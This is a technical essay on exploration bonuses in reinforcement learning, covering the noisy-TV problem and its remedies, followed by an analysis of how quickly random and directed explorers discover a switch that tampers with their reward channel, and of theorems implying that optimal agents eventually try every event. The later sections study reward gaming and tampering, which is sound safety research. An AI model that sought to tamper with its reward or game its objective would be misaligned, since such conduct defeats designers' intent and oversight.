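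Many Atari experiments use "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the new one. OpenAI, whose researchers developed RND, notes that this makes moving from one room to the next unpredictable. An agent that stays near a doorway can therefore keep getting large prediction errors. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022) argue in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* that an agent can't trap itself using sticky actions, because the repetition doesn't depend on its choices. However, the agent can choose to stay where the repetition matters.

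Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, measured how much a noisy region impairs learning. Each cell in their 30-by-30 grid shows a screen of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in the left half always shows the same pattern, while cells in the right half show a new random pattern on every visit. The agent starts at the boundary, and a network learns to predict the screen from the cell's position. The methods differ only in the bonus. The table gives the network's average error on the fixed screens, measured as the distance between the predicted and actual pixels and averaged over five runs.

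| Bonus | Error on the fixed screens after 35,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND, given the screen | 6.84 |
| RND, given the cell's position | 2.22 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| Improvement in prediction after one update | 2.94 |
| Prediction error minus a learned estimate of the noise | 1.86 |
| Prediction error minus the true noise | 1.74 |

A network that predicts 0.5 for every pixel has an error of √(200 · 0.25), or about 7.07. The agent that sought prediction error therefore ended with a model that could predict almost nothing about the learnable half. Moving at random was a strong alternative because the grid has no obstacles.

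The result for visit counts is harder to interpret. A count doesn't depend on what the screen shows, so attraction to noise can't explain the high error. Bhaskara and Wang say the count bonus spreads visits broadly whether or not a cell is learnable, but random moves ignore learnability too.

### Why random network distillation is not immune

RND was supposed to solve the problem because what it predicts never depends on chance, so OpenAI called it "immune to the noisy-TV problem".

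This claim is reasonable for a television with a few channels. Once the agent has seen each picture many times, the predictor handles all of them well, even if their order is random. But RND measures whether a screen is new, and a television showing random pixels almost never repeats a screen. Even 200 black or white pixels can form about 10^60 patterns. In the grid, RND did about as badly as prediction error when its networks received the screen, and slightly better than random moves when they received only the position.

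Mavor-Parker and colleagues found the same weakness in several environments. In Minigrid, a set of simple gridworlds, they used mazes of four and six rooms and made an otherwise useless action fill about half of the next observation with random numbers. RND explored well without this noise but poorly with it. The noise hardly affected an agent with a bonus for disagreement between several models.

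Mavor-Parker and colleagues then added an action to *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders* that replaced the next frame with random photographs, and trained agents on the bonus alone. Agents using RND and inverse-model curiosity both did worse, and disagreement no longer reliably kept agents out of the trap. The disagreement agent did considerably worse in *Super Mario Bros.* when the screen showed random pixels instead of photographs. The models may need a lot of data before they all predict the average and stop disagreeing. They suggest that these estimates of epistemic uncertainty fail when the trap contains many new states.

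They also identified a trap already present in the Atari game *Bank Heist*, in which the player drives a car through mazes, robs banks and drops dynamite. Whenever the car leaves the maze and re-enters, the banks appear in new random places. An agent trained only on inverse-model curiosity learned to keep leaving and re-entering while dropping dynamite, because it could not predict the explosions or the banks' new locations.

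### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues' remedy, the aleatoric mapping agent (AMA), estimates how random each event is. Its network predicts both the next observation and the variance of that observation. The bonus is

squared error − η · predicted variance

where the designer chooses η. For each number in the observation, training minimises

squared error / v + λ · ln v

where v is the predicted variance. The first term makes the network predict a high variance where its errors are large, and the second stops it from predicting a high variance everywhere. If the average squared error stays fixed, the sum is smallest when v equals that error divided by λ. For the coin-flip pixel with λ = 1, v is 0.25. The average bonus is then zero if η is 1, and −0.25 if η is 2, which is the value they used for the two video games. With η = 2, the agent has a reason to avoid noise, not just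 to ignore it.

The same calculation applies to errors that more training would remove. If the network learns a regular pattern slowly, it may treat the remaining error as noise, and the bonus disappears too soon. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the method may subtract more or less than the true noise. They also note that predicted variances can be unreliable for unfamiliar states, the ones an exploring agent most needs to judge.

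AMA worked well in tests, but its performance depended on the settings. In Minigrid with λ = 0.1 and η = 1, the agent visited 100 new states without the switch and 92 with it. With λ = 1, which in theory makes the predicted variance match the average error, it visited 85 without the switch and only 5 with it. In *Super Mario Bros.*, AMA did much better than the other methods when the extra action was available, but RND and inverse-model curiosity did better when it was not. The setting that took AMA furthest without the extra action (a distance of 1,092) was also its worst setting with the extra action (451).

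In *Bank Heist*, the new agent avoided the trap at the side of the maze. The version that predicted pixels learned that the police don't chase a car that robs no banks, so it could explore without interruption. The agent explored the maze well in four of the five runs and stopped exploring in the fifth.

### Rewarding progress instead of error

Schmidhuber's remedy, rewarding the agent for improving its predictions, works only if the agent can measure that improvement reliably. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, a bonus for the drop in prediction error after one update did worse than random moves. They attribute this to the method's reliance on a single noisy sample.

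Hou and colleagues instead compare the current error with an average. Their method, learning progress monitoring (LPM), uses one network to predict the next observation and another to predict how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The second network trains on a limited store of recent errors. The bonus is

expected logarithm of the earlier error − logarithm of the current error

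If an update reduces the error on some event from 0.25 to 0.10, the bonus is about 0.92. For a coin-flip pixel, the error is 0.25 before and after the update, so the bonus is zero. Because of the logarithm, the bonus depends only on the proportional improvement, so halving a tiny error earns as much as halving a large one.

Hou and colleagues prove, for a simplified model with normally distributed noise, that the bonus is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and is zero exactly when the gain is zero. Without the average, the bonus could be negative even when the agent had learned something. Because a bonus may exceed the minimum by any amount, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the more informative of two events gets the larger bonus.

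One test used pairs of handwritten digits, some with a fixed second digit and some with a random one. The LPM bonus fell to zero for both kinds after about 150 training steps. The AMA bonus took about 400 steps and until then differed between the two kinds, so an agent would have favoured the random pairs. In a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 possible states, LPM visited the most states with both kinds of noise, averaging 1,434 when one wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when standing still produced a random photograph. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from states visited earlier in the episode did best, with 1,276.

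Hou and colleagues also tested agents on a simulated car in a valley. In the noisy version, the agent could use an extra control that froze the car and returned a random observation. The table shows the share of 100 regions of the state space that each agent visited, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
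| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| AMA | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Inverse-model curiosity | 90.9% | 12.8% |

LPM lost the least, but its lead over disagreement is small compared with its standard deviation of 14.6 points across runs. AMA, which had resisted noise in its developers' tests, lost 60 percent of its coverage here. How well a remedy works evidently depends on the environment and the settings.

In a third approach, Bhaskara and Wang compare the model's current error with the error that will remain once it has learned all it can. A second network, the critic, estimates this remaining error from the errors left after each update. The critic only has to learn how hard each screen is to predict, which is easier than predicting the screen. After 400 of the 35,000 steps, its estimate for the random cells was within 5 percent of the true value of 7.07. In the last 5,000 steps, the agent spent 71 percent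 of its time in the half with fixed screens. An agent moving at random spent 43 percent of its time there, and one that knew the true noise level spent 95 percent. Bhaskara and Wang have tested the method only on this grid.

### Which kinds of knowledge-seeking reward noise

In *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) studied agents that perfectly maximise a bonus for gathering information and have no other goal. Such an agent has a list of possible environments and gives each a probability, which it updates with every observation.

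Aslanides, Leike and Hutter explain in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* why some of these agents mistake noise for information. An observation can be improbable because the agent doesn't know which environment it is in, or because the environment is random. Under the Shannon objective, the reward is the negative logarithm of an observation's probability, and under the Square objective it is minus the probability itself. Both therefore give less probable observations a higher reward, whatever the reason they are improbable. The third objective rewards information gain, which is the drop in the entropy of the agent's beliefs.

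Suppose an agent can either flip a coin it knows to be fair or look into a box that holds a 0 or a 1. The digit never changes, and at first the agent considers 0 and 1 equally likely.

| Objective | Each coin flip | First look in the box | Later looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Square | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Information gain | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |

Under Shannon and Square, the first look in the box is worth no more than a coin flip, and every later look is worth less. Only information gain makes looking in the box worth more than flipping the coin. If nothing in the environment is random, Shannon and Square also lead the agent to seek knowledge.

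Orseau and colleagues proved that the information-gain agent does not treat noise as information, avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, and learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. These guarantees cover an agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate, including random ones. But no practical agent could carry out the calculation, and Aslanides and colleagues stress that such agents are models of rational behaviour, not efficient algorithms.

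### The alarm environment

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* gives a simple environment in which several popular bonuses lead the agent to skip its one informative action. A machine has an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. The agent's first action fixes the machine's mode permanently:

- If the agent inspects the machine, the display shows whether the alarm will ever ring, along with a random colour. After that, the display stays off.
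- If the agent plays, the first display is random and says nothing about the alarm. From then on, the agent can press either of two buttons, each of which produces its own digit in a random colour.

In both modes, the agent can tell at every second step whether the alarm is ringing. It also knows from the start how the display works, so it learns nothing from playing with the buttons.

Inspecting the machine is better than playing it because an agent that has inspected it could generate a record just like the one it would have obtained by playing, copying the alarm signals and making up the display with coin flips. An agent that has only played can't reproduce what inspection would have shown. However long the alarm has been silent, it may ring later or never, so a guess about the answer must be wrong at least half the time in one of those cases.

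The count bonus nevertheless favours playing. The four combinations of digit and colour count as separate observations. After inspection, the agent sees the same blank observation at almost every step, while the buttons keep producing all four. Over 10,000 steps, an agent that presses the two buttons equally often collects a total bonus of about 364, compared with about 200 for one that inspected the machine. The paper proves that every policy that maximises the count bonus over 64 or more steps skips inspection.

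A surprise bonus has the same effect. If the agent initially thinks the alarm is equally likely to ring or never to ring, the agent gets a bonus of 2 bits for the first observation in either mode. After that, it gets another bit from the random colour at every second step, but only if it has chosen to play.

Empowerment, which measures how much the agent's actions can influence what it observes later, also favours playing. The buttons determine the digit, so they give the agent one bit of influence at every second step, whereas inspection switches the display off and leaves the agent with none. A filter for noise would not remove this attraction, because it comes from control rather than randomness.

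Four other bonuses depend on changes in the agent's beliefs, and all favour inspection if the agent discounts later rewards. They are information gain, the Brier bonus (the sum of squared changes in the probabilities), the absolute bonus (the sum of the sizes of those changes) and the Hellinger bonus (which uses the square roots of the probabilities).

A second environment distinguishes these four bonuses. It has four unknown bits, and all 16 combinations are equally likely. The agent can learn all four bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. The absolute bonus is 1.875 for learning all four at once, but 1 for each bit learned separately, for a total of 3, so the agent chooses to learn less. The Hellinger bonus has the same flaw. Information gain favors learning all four, because it gives a bonus of 4 bits for that option and 3 for the other.

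| Bonus | Inspects the alarm? | Learns all four bits? |
|---|---|---|
| Count | No | – |
| Surprise (Shannon or Square) | No | – |
| Empowerment | No | – |
| Absolute or Hellinger | Yes | No |
| Information gain or Brier | Yes | Yes |

In the alarm environment, even information gain and the Brier bonus need some discounting or a finite deadline to favour inspection. Without either, the total information gain is 2 bits whether or not the agent inspects, because a long enough silence leaves almost no doubt. When there are finitely many possible environments, each with some initial probability, the undiscounted versions also reward every improvement in exploration. All these results concern agents that maximise the bonus perfectly. A real agent might inspect the machine by chance while still learning.

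### Lost frontiers and dangerous places

A bonus can also mislead an agent when nothing is random. Ecoffet and colleagues, who developed Go-Explore, describe a failure they call detachment, in which an agent loses track of a promising area it has only partly explored. Suppose an agent starts between two long corridors. It explores the first 50 cells of the left corridor, then happens to enter the right one and spends a long time collecting bonuses there. Meanwhile, its policy network may lose the moves needed to go down the left corridor. The agent would still earn a full bonus for reaching the next cell on the left, but the 50 cells before it now offer almost no bonus to draw the agent back.

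An agent using a method such as MBIE-EB, which keeps every count and recalculates the value of whole routes, would not forget the left corridor. Go-Explore's archive of states gives agents in large environments a similar memory. Go-Explore also returns the agent to a stored state before exploring, which prevents what Ecoffet and colleagues call derailment, in which exploratory actions throw the agent off course before it reaches the frontier.

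In the *Montezuma's Revenge* experiments, Go-Explore returned to a place by restoring a saved state of the game, which is impossible in most physical environments. The archive must also merge similar screens, or a television that never repeats itself could fill it with useless entries.

Novelty can also attract an agent to danger. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* describes agents in *Montezuma's Revenge* that kept jumping over a moving skull or passing between laser gates after they had collected all the rewards they knew how to get. The paper suggests that dangerous states are rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach. With a bonus of 1/√n, for example, a position beside the skull earns the agent a bonus of 0.1 if it has been there 100 times, while a safe platform it has visited a million times earns 0.001. Dying also did little to deter the agent, because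 its total intrinsic reward carried over into the next game.

### The bonus as a reward to exploit

OpenAI reports two cases in which agents trained on curiosity alone pursued something other than the aim of the game. In *Bowling*, the agent played better than agents trained on a simplified version of the game's score. OpenAI thinks the agent was attracted to the scoreboard, which flashes unpredictably after a strike. In *Pong*, a curious agent playing against the computer tried to prolong the game instead of winning.

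In all these examples, the agent can obtain the bonus in ways its designers did not intend. Leike and colleagues would class this as reward gaming, because the agent exploits the bonus without changing how the program computes it. Burda and colleagues warn that an agent that creates its own randomness "can reward itself without making any actual progress". Such an agent comes close to having a delusion box, a hypothetical device that lets an agent choose its own observations.

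Even a small bonus can outweigh the task reward if it never shrinks. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 receives a bonus of β times its squared prediction error and can watch a coin-flip pixel forever. Watching is worth 0.25β/(1 − 0.99), or 25β. A single reward of 1 that is 100 steps away is worth about 0.37. If β is greater than about 0.015, the agent keeps watching the pixel.

An agent that stays at the noisy television is also unlikely to discover a distant way to alter its extrinsic reward. Remedies for the noisy-TV problem remove this accidental barrier, because an agent that stops watching the television goes back to exploring the rest of its environment.

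## How soon each kind of exploration finds a route to the reward channel

An agent that learns only by trial and error can't learn to alter its reward until it has come across a way to do so. A small model illustrates how long this takes with random and with directed exploration. Real reward channels are more complicated, but the arithmetic shows which features of the agent and its environment matter most.

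### A switch at the end of a side path

The agent has four actions in every state. At the start, one action does the task and gives a reward of 1, one leads onto a side path, and two do nothing. On the path, one action in each state leads further along and the other three return the agent to the start. The k-th correct action presses a switch that raises the observed reward to 10 for that step, and the agent then returns to the start. Every action at the start begins a new attempt to reach the switch, so doing the task counts as a failed attempt.

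Once an epsilon-greedy agent has learned the task, its greedy action at the start is to do the task again, and its greedy action on the path is to go back. It advances only when it acts at random and picks the correct action, which has a probability of 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.025 at each step. It therefore needs 40^k attempts on average, which is 40 for k = 1, 64,000 for k = 3 and about 4.1 billion for k = 6.

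Now take a directed agent that must try each state-action pair once and still values the unknown above the task. There are 4k pairs, and every attempt tries at least one new one, so the agent presses the switch within 4k attempts. For k = 6, that is 24. (The exact maximum is 19, because each of the six states has only three wrong actions.)

If the agent instead treats a pair as unknown until it has tried that pair m times, as R-max does, the limit rises to 4km. The last column of the table gives the value of m at which this limit equals the epsilon-greedy average.

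| Correct actions needed (k) | Epsilon-greedy (ε = 0.1): average attempts | Directed, m = 1: most attempts | Directed, m = 100: most attempts | m at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4 | 400 | 10 |
| 3 | 64,000 | 12 | 1,200 | about 5,300 |
| 6 | about 4.1 billion | 24 | 2,400 | about 170 million |

The theory requires a still larger m. For k = 6, with a maximum reward of 10, a tolerance of 1 and a horizon of ten steps, Brafman and Tennenholtz's formula gives about 14 billion trials of each pair. R-max's limit is then about 330 billion attempts, some 80 times the epsilon-greedy average. Under the same settings, the limit is below that average only when k is at least 8. The proofs therefore do not show that directed exploration finds a six-step route sooner. That conclusion depends on the much smaller thresholds that people use in practice.

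### What makes the random search slow

As on the chain, the epsilon-greedy agent is slow mostly because it has learned about a reward close to the start. An agent acting uniformly at random needs 4^6 = 4,096 attempts on average to press the switch at the end of a six-step path, a millionth as many as the epsilon-greedy agent needs.

For the same reason, halving ε to 0.05 multiplies the average number of attempts by 2^k, which is 64 for a six-step path. *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards* (Majadas, García and Fernández, 2021) reports a related effect in a grid environment where an attacker altered the rewards. Agents that explored with a lower probability learned policies more robust to the false rewards. Because the attacker did the tampering, the result concerns how exploration affects learning from a corrupted reward, not how soon an agent finds a switch.

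The random search is barely faster when mistakes set the agent back less. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) analyses a chain in which a wrong move sends the agent back one step rather than to the start, and the greedy action is still in the wrong direction. The time to reach the far end still grows exponentially with the length of the chain. With the side-path model's numbers and k = 6, the agent takes about 3.8 billion steps on average, compared with 4.2 billion when every mistake sends it back to the start.

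Reward along the way does help. If each correct action on the path gave more reward than the task, an epsilon-greedy agent could learn the actions one at a time. It would need about 40 tries to find each new action, and these tries would add up instead of multiplying.

Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, observed both effects in a gridworld where stepping off an invisible path sends the agent back. They trained several kinds of neural network with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. Each network trained for 20 million steps, with or without a novelty bonus.

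When the only reward was for reaching the goal, networks with memory succeeded in 14 to 20 percent of test episodes without a bonus. Adding a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path did not change the best policy, but success without a bonus fell to zero for every network, because the agents learned to stay on squares they knew to be safe. With either of two novelty bonuses, the best network still succeeded in almost 60 percent of episodes. One of these bonuses was only about a third of the size of the penalty.

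When the researchers instead rewarded the agent for each step forward along the path, one network's success rate without a bonus rose from 16 to 75 percent. Adding the denser of the two bonuses then reduced it to 61 percent. A novelty bonus therefore helps an agent reach a distant goal most when nothing else rewards the steps towards it. The experiment supports the reasoning behind the model but not its numbers, because the experiment had no reward channel to tamper with and PPO explores differently from epsilon-greedy.

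### Agents with a learned bonus

The directed agent in the table prefers actions it has never tried. An agent with a learned novelty bonus usually lacks this preference, but the bonus can still lead it back to the furthest state it has reached.

Suppose such an agent follows the known part of the path whenever it acts greedily, but still takes a random action on 10 percent of steps. At the furthest state, it has a 2.5 percent chance of randomly taking the next correct action. At each earlier step, it has a 7.5 percent chance of randomly taking a wrong one. For k = 6, it needs about 290 attempts on average. This is far more than 24, but epsilon-greedy without a bonus needs about 14 million times as many.

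Mistakes along the way matter more on longer paths. An agent that must take 50 known actions in a row completes them without a mistake on about 2 percent of attempts. *Directed Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested this problem on a chain of 40 states where a mistake could return the agent to the beginning. Q-learning with a bonus and occasional random actions took a long time to reach the goal consistently. With the paper's own method, the agent acts at random only after reaching the state it set out for, so random actions can't interrupt the journey.

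A learned bonus loses its advantage if the path doesn't look new. An agent that judges novelty from a camera image gets no bonus for changing a number in a computer's memory, unless the change affects the image. If every state on the path looks like the start, the bonus gives the agent no reason to follow it, and the agent again needs 4.1 billion attempts. In one task that Malegaonkar and colleagues used, the agent had to repeat a sequence of symbols from memory while its observation stayed the same. One bonus rewarded an observation only the first time it appeared in each episode, so it gave the agent nothing, and the agent learned no better with it than without it.

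A source of noise can have the same effect. Suppose one of the two idle actions at the start shows a new random picture each time, and the agent's bonus for failing to predict the picture exceeds the task reward. Once the bonuses on the path have faded, the greedy action at each step of the path leads back to the pictures. An agent that also acts at random on 10 percent of steps then needs as many attempts to press the switch as an ordinary epsilon-greedy agent, while one that never acts at random may never press it.

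### When epsilon-greedy gets there first

R-max explores only while an unknown action might be better than the best option it knows. As on the chain, it also discounts an unknown action more the farther away it is. With γ = 0.9 and a task reward of 1, it travels to an unknown action in the k-th state only if 0.9^(k−1) · Rmax > 1.

If the designer sets the assumed maximum reward, Rmax, to 10, the agent will test the last action on any path of up to 22 steps. The limit falls to 7 steps if Rmax is 2, and to 4 if Rmax is 1.5. A designer who considers only the task might well set Rmax to 1, the highest reward the task can give. The agent then stops exploring once it has found the task, because no unknown action looks better. With m = 1, it can press the switch at the end of a six-step path only if it runs straight down the path before it has tried the task, and the probability of that is about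 1 in 2,000.

An epsilon-greedy agent with a fixed ε doesn't stop exploring. Its chance of having pressed the switch is about 22 percent after a billion attempts and 91 percent after ten billion. In this case, it is more likely than the optimistic agent to discover the switch in the long run, because the optimistic agent's assumed maximum reward is lower than the rewards that tampering would produce.

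The difference also matters little when the switch is one action away, because both kinds of agent then find it almost immediately by the standards of most training runs. An epsilon-greedy agent presses it after 40 attempts on average. An R-max agent with m = 100 needs only four attempts on average if it breaks ties at random, but if it always breaks them in the same order, it might first try each of the three other actions 100 times.

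### Reaching the switch, repeating it and valuing reward

An agent can press the switch once without learning to press it. For example, a tabular Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1, γ = 0.9 and a table that starts at zero must press the switch seven times before pressing becomes its greedy action in the last state of the six-step path. Doing the task forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so going back to it from that state is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Pressing the switch and then returning to the task is worth 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19, but the first press raises the table entry only from 0 to 1.9, so the greedy action is still to go back. An epsilon-greedy agent would need about 29 billion attempts to make the seven presses by chance, and it would still have to learn the five earlier steps.

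An R-max agent with m = 1 records the reward after one press and recalculates the value of the whole route. Repeating the six steps forever is worth about 12.6, compared with 10 for the task, so the agent adopts the route once it has nothing better to explore. It does so quickly mainly because it plans with a model, and an epsilon-greedy agent that planned the same way could also adopt the route after a single press.

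The exploration rule determines when the agent first presses the switch, and the learning algorithm determines how many presses it takes to establish the behaviour. The exploration rule can also shorten the time between presses, because a bonus can draw the agent back to the switch. If each press produces a picture the agent has never seen, a count bonus of 1/√n stays at 1 instead of falling to 0.1 by the hundredth press. An agent trained on the bonus alone could then learn to press the switch even though it ignores the reward that the switch alters.

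In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested a tampering action that needed no search. The agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It also received an intrinsic reward for relieving three artificial needs, which it normally did by seeing new views, picking up objects and opening doors. In one version, an otherwise useless action reset all three needs and gave the agent the reward for relieving them. The action was one of seven available at every step, so an agent acting at random would take it about once every seven steps. PPO agents learned the task in 71 of 80 runs without the reset and in 2 of 80 with it.

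All 80 agents with the reset used it repeatedly, but their policies remained close to random, so this doesn't mean that they had learned to seek it. When the needs grew slowly, the agents pressed the reset on 6 to 10 percent of steps, below the 14 percent expected by chance. When the needs grew faster, they pressed it on 19 to 27 percent. The best trajectories Metoyer found under the same reward used the reset once or twice and still completed the task. The result is better evidence that easy tampering can disrupt learning than that the agents preferred tampering to the task.

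In one of the settings, a penalty of 0.1 per press raised the number of successful runs from 1 in 20 to 20 in 20. The penalty changed what the agents learned from the action, but the action was just as easy to find as before. In seven runs, the agent still used it at least once per episode on average.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) repeated the test with an intrinsic reward that an automated search had selected because it helped agents learn. The reset action was absent during the search. When it was available, the average success rate over training fell from 83 to 14 percent. Agents pressed the reset more often than chance early in training but ended up pressing it less often than chance, on about 8 percent of steps.

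An agent can also be designed to discover a route to the reward channel without necessarily adopting it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* describes a gridworld in which one square gives a high observed reward but little true reward. Epsilon-greedy Q-learning came to spend almost all its time there. The paper compares it with a quantilising agent, which walks at random until it has visited every square, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is high enough. This agent was certain to find the false reward, but it often settled on a square with a real one. If a similar agent in the side-path model accepted any observed reward of at least 1, it would choose the task or the switch with equal probability.

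An agent may also be unable to learn from what it finds. In the invisible-path experiment, a novelty bonus raised one network's success rate from 17 to 63 percent but another's only from 14 to 18 percent. The success rate of a network with no memory fell from 6 percent to almost zero. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that the bonus exposes an agent to the path, but the agent needs adequate memory to turn this exposure into success.

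An agent can learn to press the switch without valuing reward itself. The Q-learner's table records only which actions are worth taking in which states, so it would not help the agent find the switch if someone moved it to another path. An agent that valued reward itself would have a reason to look for the new location, whatever actions had worked before. Neither epsilon-greedy nor an exploration bonus directly produces this goal, although wider exploration may provide more of the experience from which an agent could learn it. An agent that could predict the switch's effect could seek it out without ever having pressed it.

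Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. This definition doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, so both agents in the side-path model start out with an instrumental goal to press the switch. The incentive is part of the situation, and exploration affects how soon an agent's behaviour begins to reflect it.

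### Sooner or later

If an environment is finite and ergodic and the agent never stops exploring, random exploration will also find the switch eventually. The proof for epsilon-greedy resembles one in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* for an agent walking at random. From any state, some sequence of at most L actions has a positive chance of leading to the switch. An epsilon-greedy agent with four actions follows that sequence with probability at least (ε/4)^L, whatever its greedy actions are. Every block of L steps therefore has at least a fixed positive chance q of reaching the switch. The probability of failing in n successive blocks is at most (1 − q)^n, which tends to zero as n grows.

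How long this takes depends on how fast the agent acts. On the six-step path, a robot that takes one action per second would need about 133 years on average with epsilon-greedy exploration, while a directed agent with m = 1 would need at most 69 seconds. A simulator that runs a million steps per second would reduce the epsilon-greedy average to about 70 minutes. If the path required ten correct actions instead of six, the epsilon-greedy average on the same simulator would be about 340 years.

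The guarantee fails if ε shrinks too quickly. Suppose ε is 1/t at step t and the switch is three actions away. An attempt that begins at step t succeeds with probability 1/(64 · t(t + 1)(t + 2)). These probabilities sum to 1/256 over all t, so the agent has at most a 0.4 percent chance of ever pressing the switch. If ε instead shrinks with the number of visits to each state, the agent keeps exploring rarely visited states and eventually succeeds, but this can take a very long time. If ε is one over the number of visits, for example, the agent needs about 10^17 visits to the start to enter the path ten times on average.

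The guarantee also fails if the environment can change permanently, for instance if someone notices the agent and closes the path. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of this each time the agent enters the six-step path and turns back. The directed agent with m = 1 turns back at most 15 times, so it has at least an 86 percent chance of reaching the switch before the path closes. The epsilon-greedy agent would turn back about 100 million times on average before succeeding, so its chance of reaching the switch in time is about one in a million.

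## Whether a capable agent would explore its own reward channel

In a 2016 survey of open problems in AI safety, Amodei and colleagues warned that common exploration methods such as epsilon-greedy and R-max do nothing to avoid danger, and that following one exploratory plan for a long time could do more harm than acting randomly. A robot that takes a random step towards a staircase may well turn back on its next move, but one following a plan to explore the staircase will keep going until it falls.

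A little knowledge can prevent such accidents. Amodei and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about them. R-max would rate the two purchases equally until it had tried both. Likewise, the agents on the side path could learn what the switch did only by pressing it. A more capable agent might work out that a physical process produces its reward without first interfering with that process. Researchers disagree about what it would do next.

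### Ergodicity and traps

Many guarantees for exploration avoid the problem by assuming an ergodic environment, where the agent can recover from every mistake. Real environments can contain traps, sets of states that an agent can enter but not leave. A robot lying broken at the bottom of the stairs is in a trap. Unlike UCRL2's regret bound, a PAC-MDP bound still holds in an environment with traps. However, it compares the agent's policy with the best policy from its current state, so by this measure a broken robot that can do nothing useful makes no further mistakes.

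Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, argue that the ergodicity assumption may have led research on safe exploration astray. An algorithm built for an ergodic environment takes no account of permanent harm, so it can fail catastrophically in a real one. Theorists therefore can't count on the algorithm still roughly working when the assumption fails, as they often hope when they simplify a problem.

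### An agent that must try everything

Cohen and colleagues drop the assumption and ask what happens to an agent that is certain to learn to act optimally. Their environments never restart and may depend on the whole history of actions and observations. They include every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and so does the value of a policy, which is a weighted average of its expected rewards from now on.

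An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the gap between its value and the best value achievable from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. The weak version requires only that the average gap over time shrink to zero.

Cohen and colleagues define an event as any condition on the agent's complete history, such as the agent being destroyed. An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed k-step plan would cause it with at least some fixed probability p. They prove that, for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, every event either happens or eventually becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. For a weakly optimal agent, every event either happens or does not remain accessible at a steady rate.

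If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would normally have many ways to destroy itself.

The theorem depends on the No Heaven assumption, that no course of action brings the agent's value arbitrarily close to 1 in the long run. The assumption allows the agent to receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as it doesn't receive nearly the maximum almost all the time.

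The proof shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose it has taken an action in a recurring situation three times and will never take it there again. Suppose also that a second environment behaves identically until the agent takes the action there a fourth time, then gives a reward of 1 forever. Because the agent never does so, it sees and does the same things in both environments. In the second, it keeps passing up an option worth 1 while its own value stays below 1, so it never becomes optimal. But the agent must be optimal in every computable environment, including this one. It must therefore take the action a fourth time and, by the same argument, a fifth.

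Cohen and colleagues extend the argument from single actions to plans of any length. The agent carries out each plan infinitely often, and each separate attempt has at least a fixed chance of causing the event. An event that stays accessible must therefore happen eventually, as in the proof for epsilon-greedy exploration.

One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested the idea, although he might have been missing something wonderful, but an asymptotically optimal agent would eventually have to test it by jumping.

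### Reward tampering as the event

The event could also be the agent's interference with its reward channel. But if tampering would let the agent set its reward to 1 forever, the environment contains a heaven and the assumption is false as stated.

This does not protect the reward channel. The proof uses the assumption only to show that the agent's own value stays below 1. An agent that earns 0.6 per step from its task and never tampers satisfies this condition, no matter how much reward it could get by tampering. But such an agent is not asymptotically optimal by definition if tampering is always available and would raise its value to nearly 1, because its value stays almost 0.4 below the optimum permanently.

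If the task itself offers a heaven, meaning nearly the maximum reward forever, the agent can be optimal without tampering. An agent that has already tampered and secured a reward of 1 can likewise stop trying other things. But Cohen and colleagues report that all existing asymptotically optimal agents would keep trying everything whether or not they could reach a heaven.

They describe three such agents. One uses posterior sampling over longer and longer periods, and the others, BayesExp and Inq, explore when they expect to gain enough information. All three direct their exploration. Epsilon-greedy agents lack the guarantee in general environments. If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/t, for example, the agent may never learn about features of the environment that appear at ever longer intervals. Upper confidence bounds have no obvious extension to environments that are not finite MDPs.

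The theorem sets no deadline or order of events, so an agent might destroy itself before it finds the reward channel, or its designers might make the channel inaccessible first. The theorem also doesn't apply to every reward-maximising agent. AIXI, an idealised agent that considers all computable environments and maximises its expected reward, is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring.

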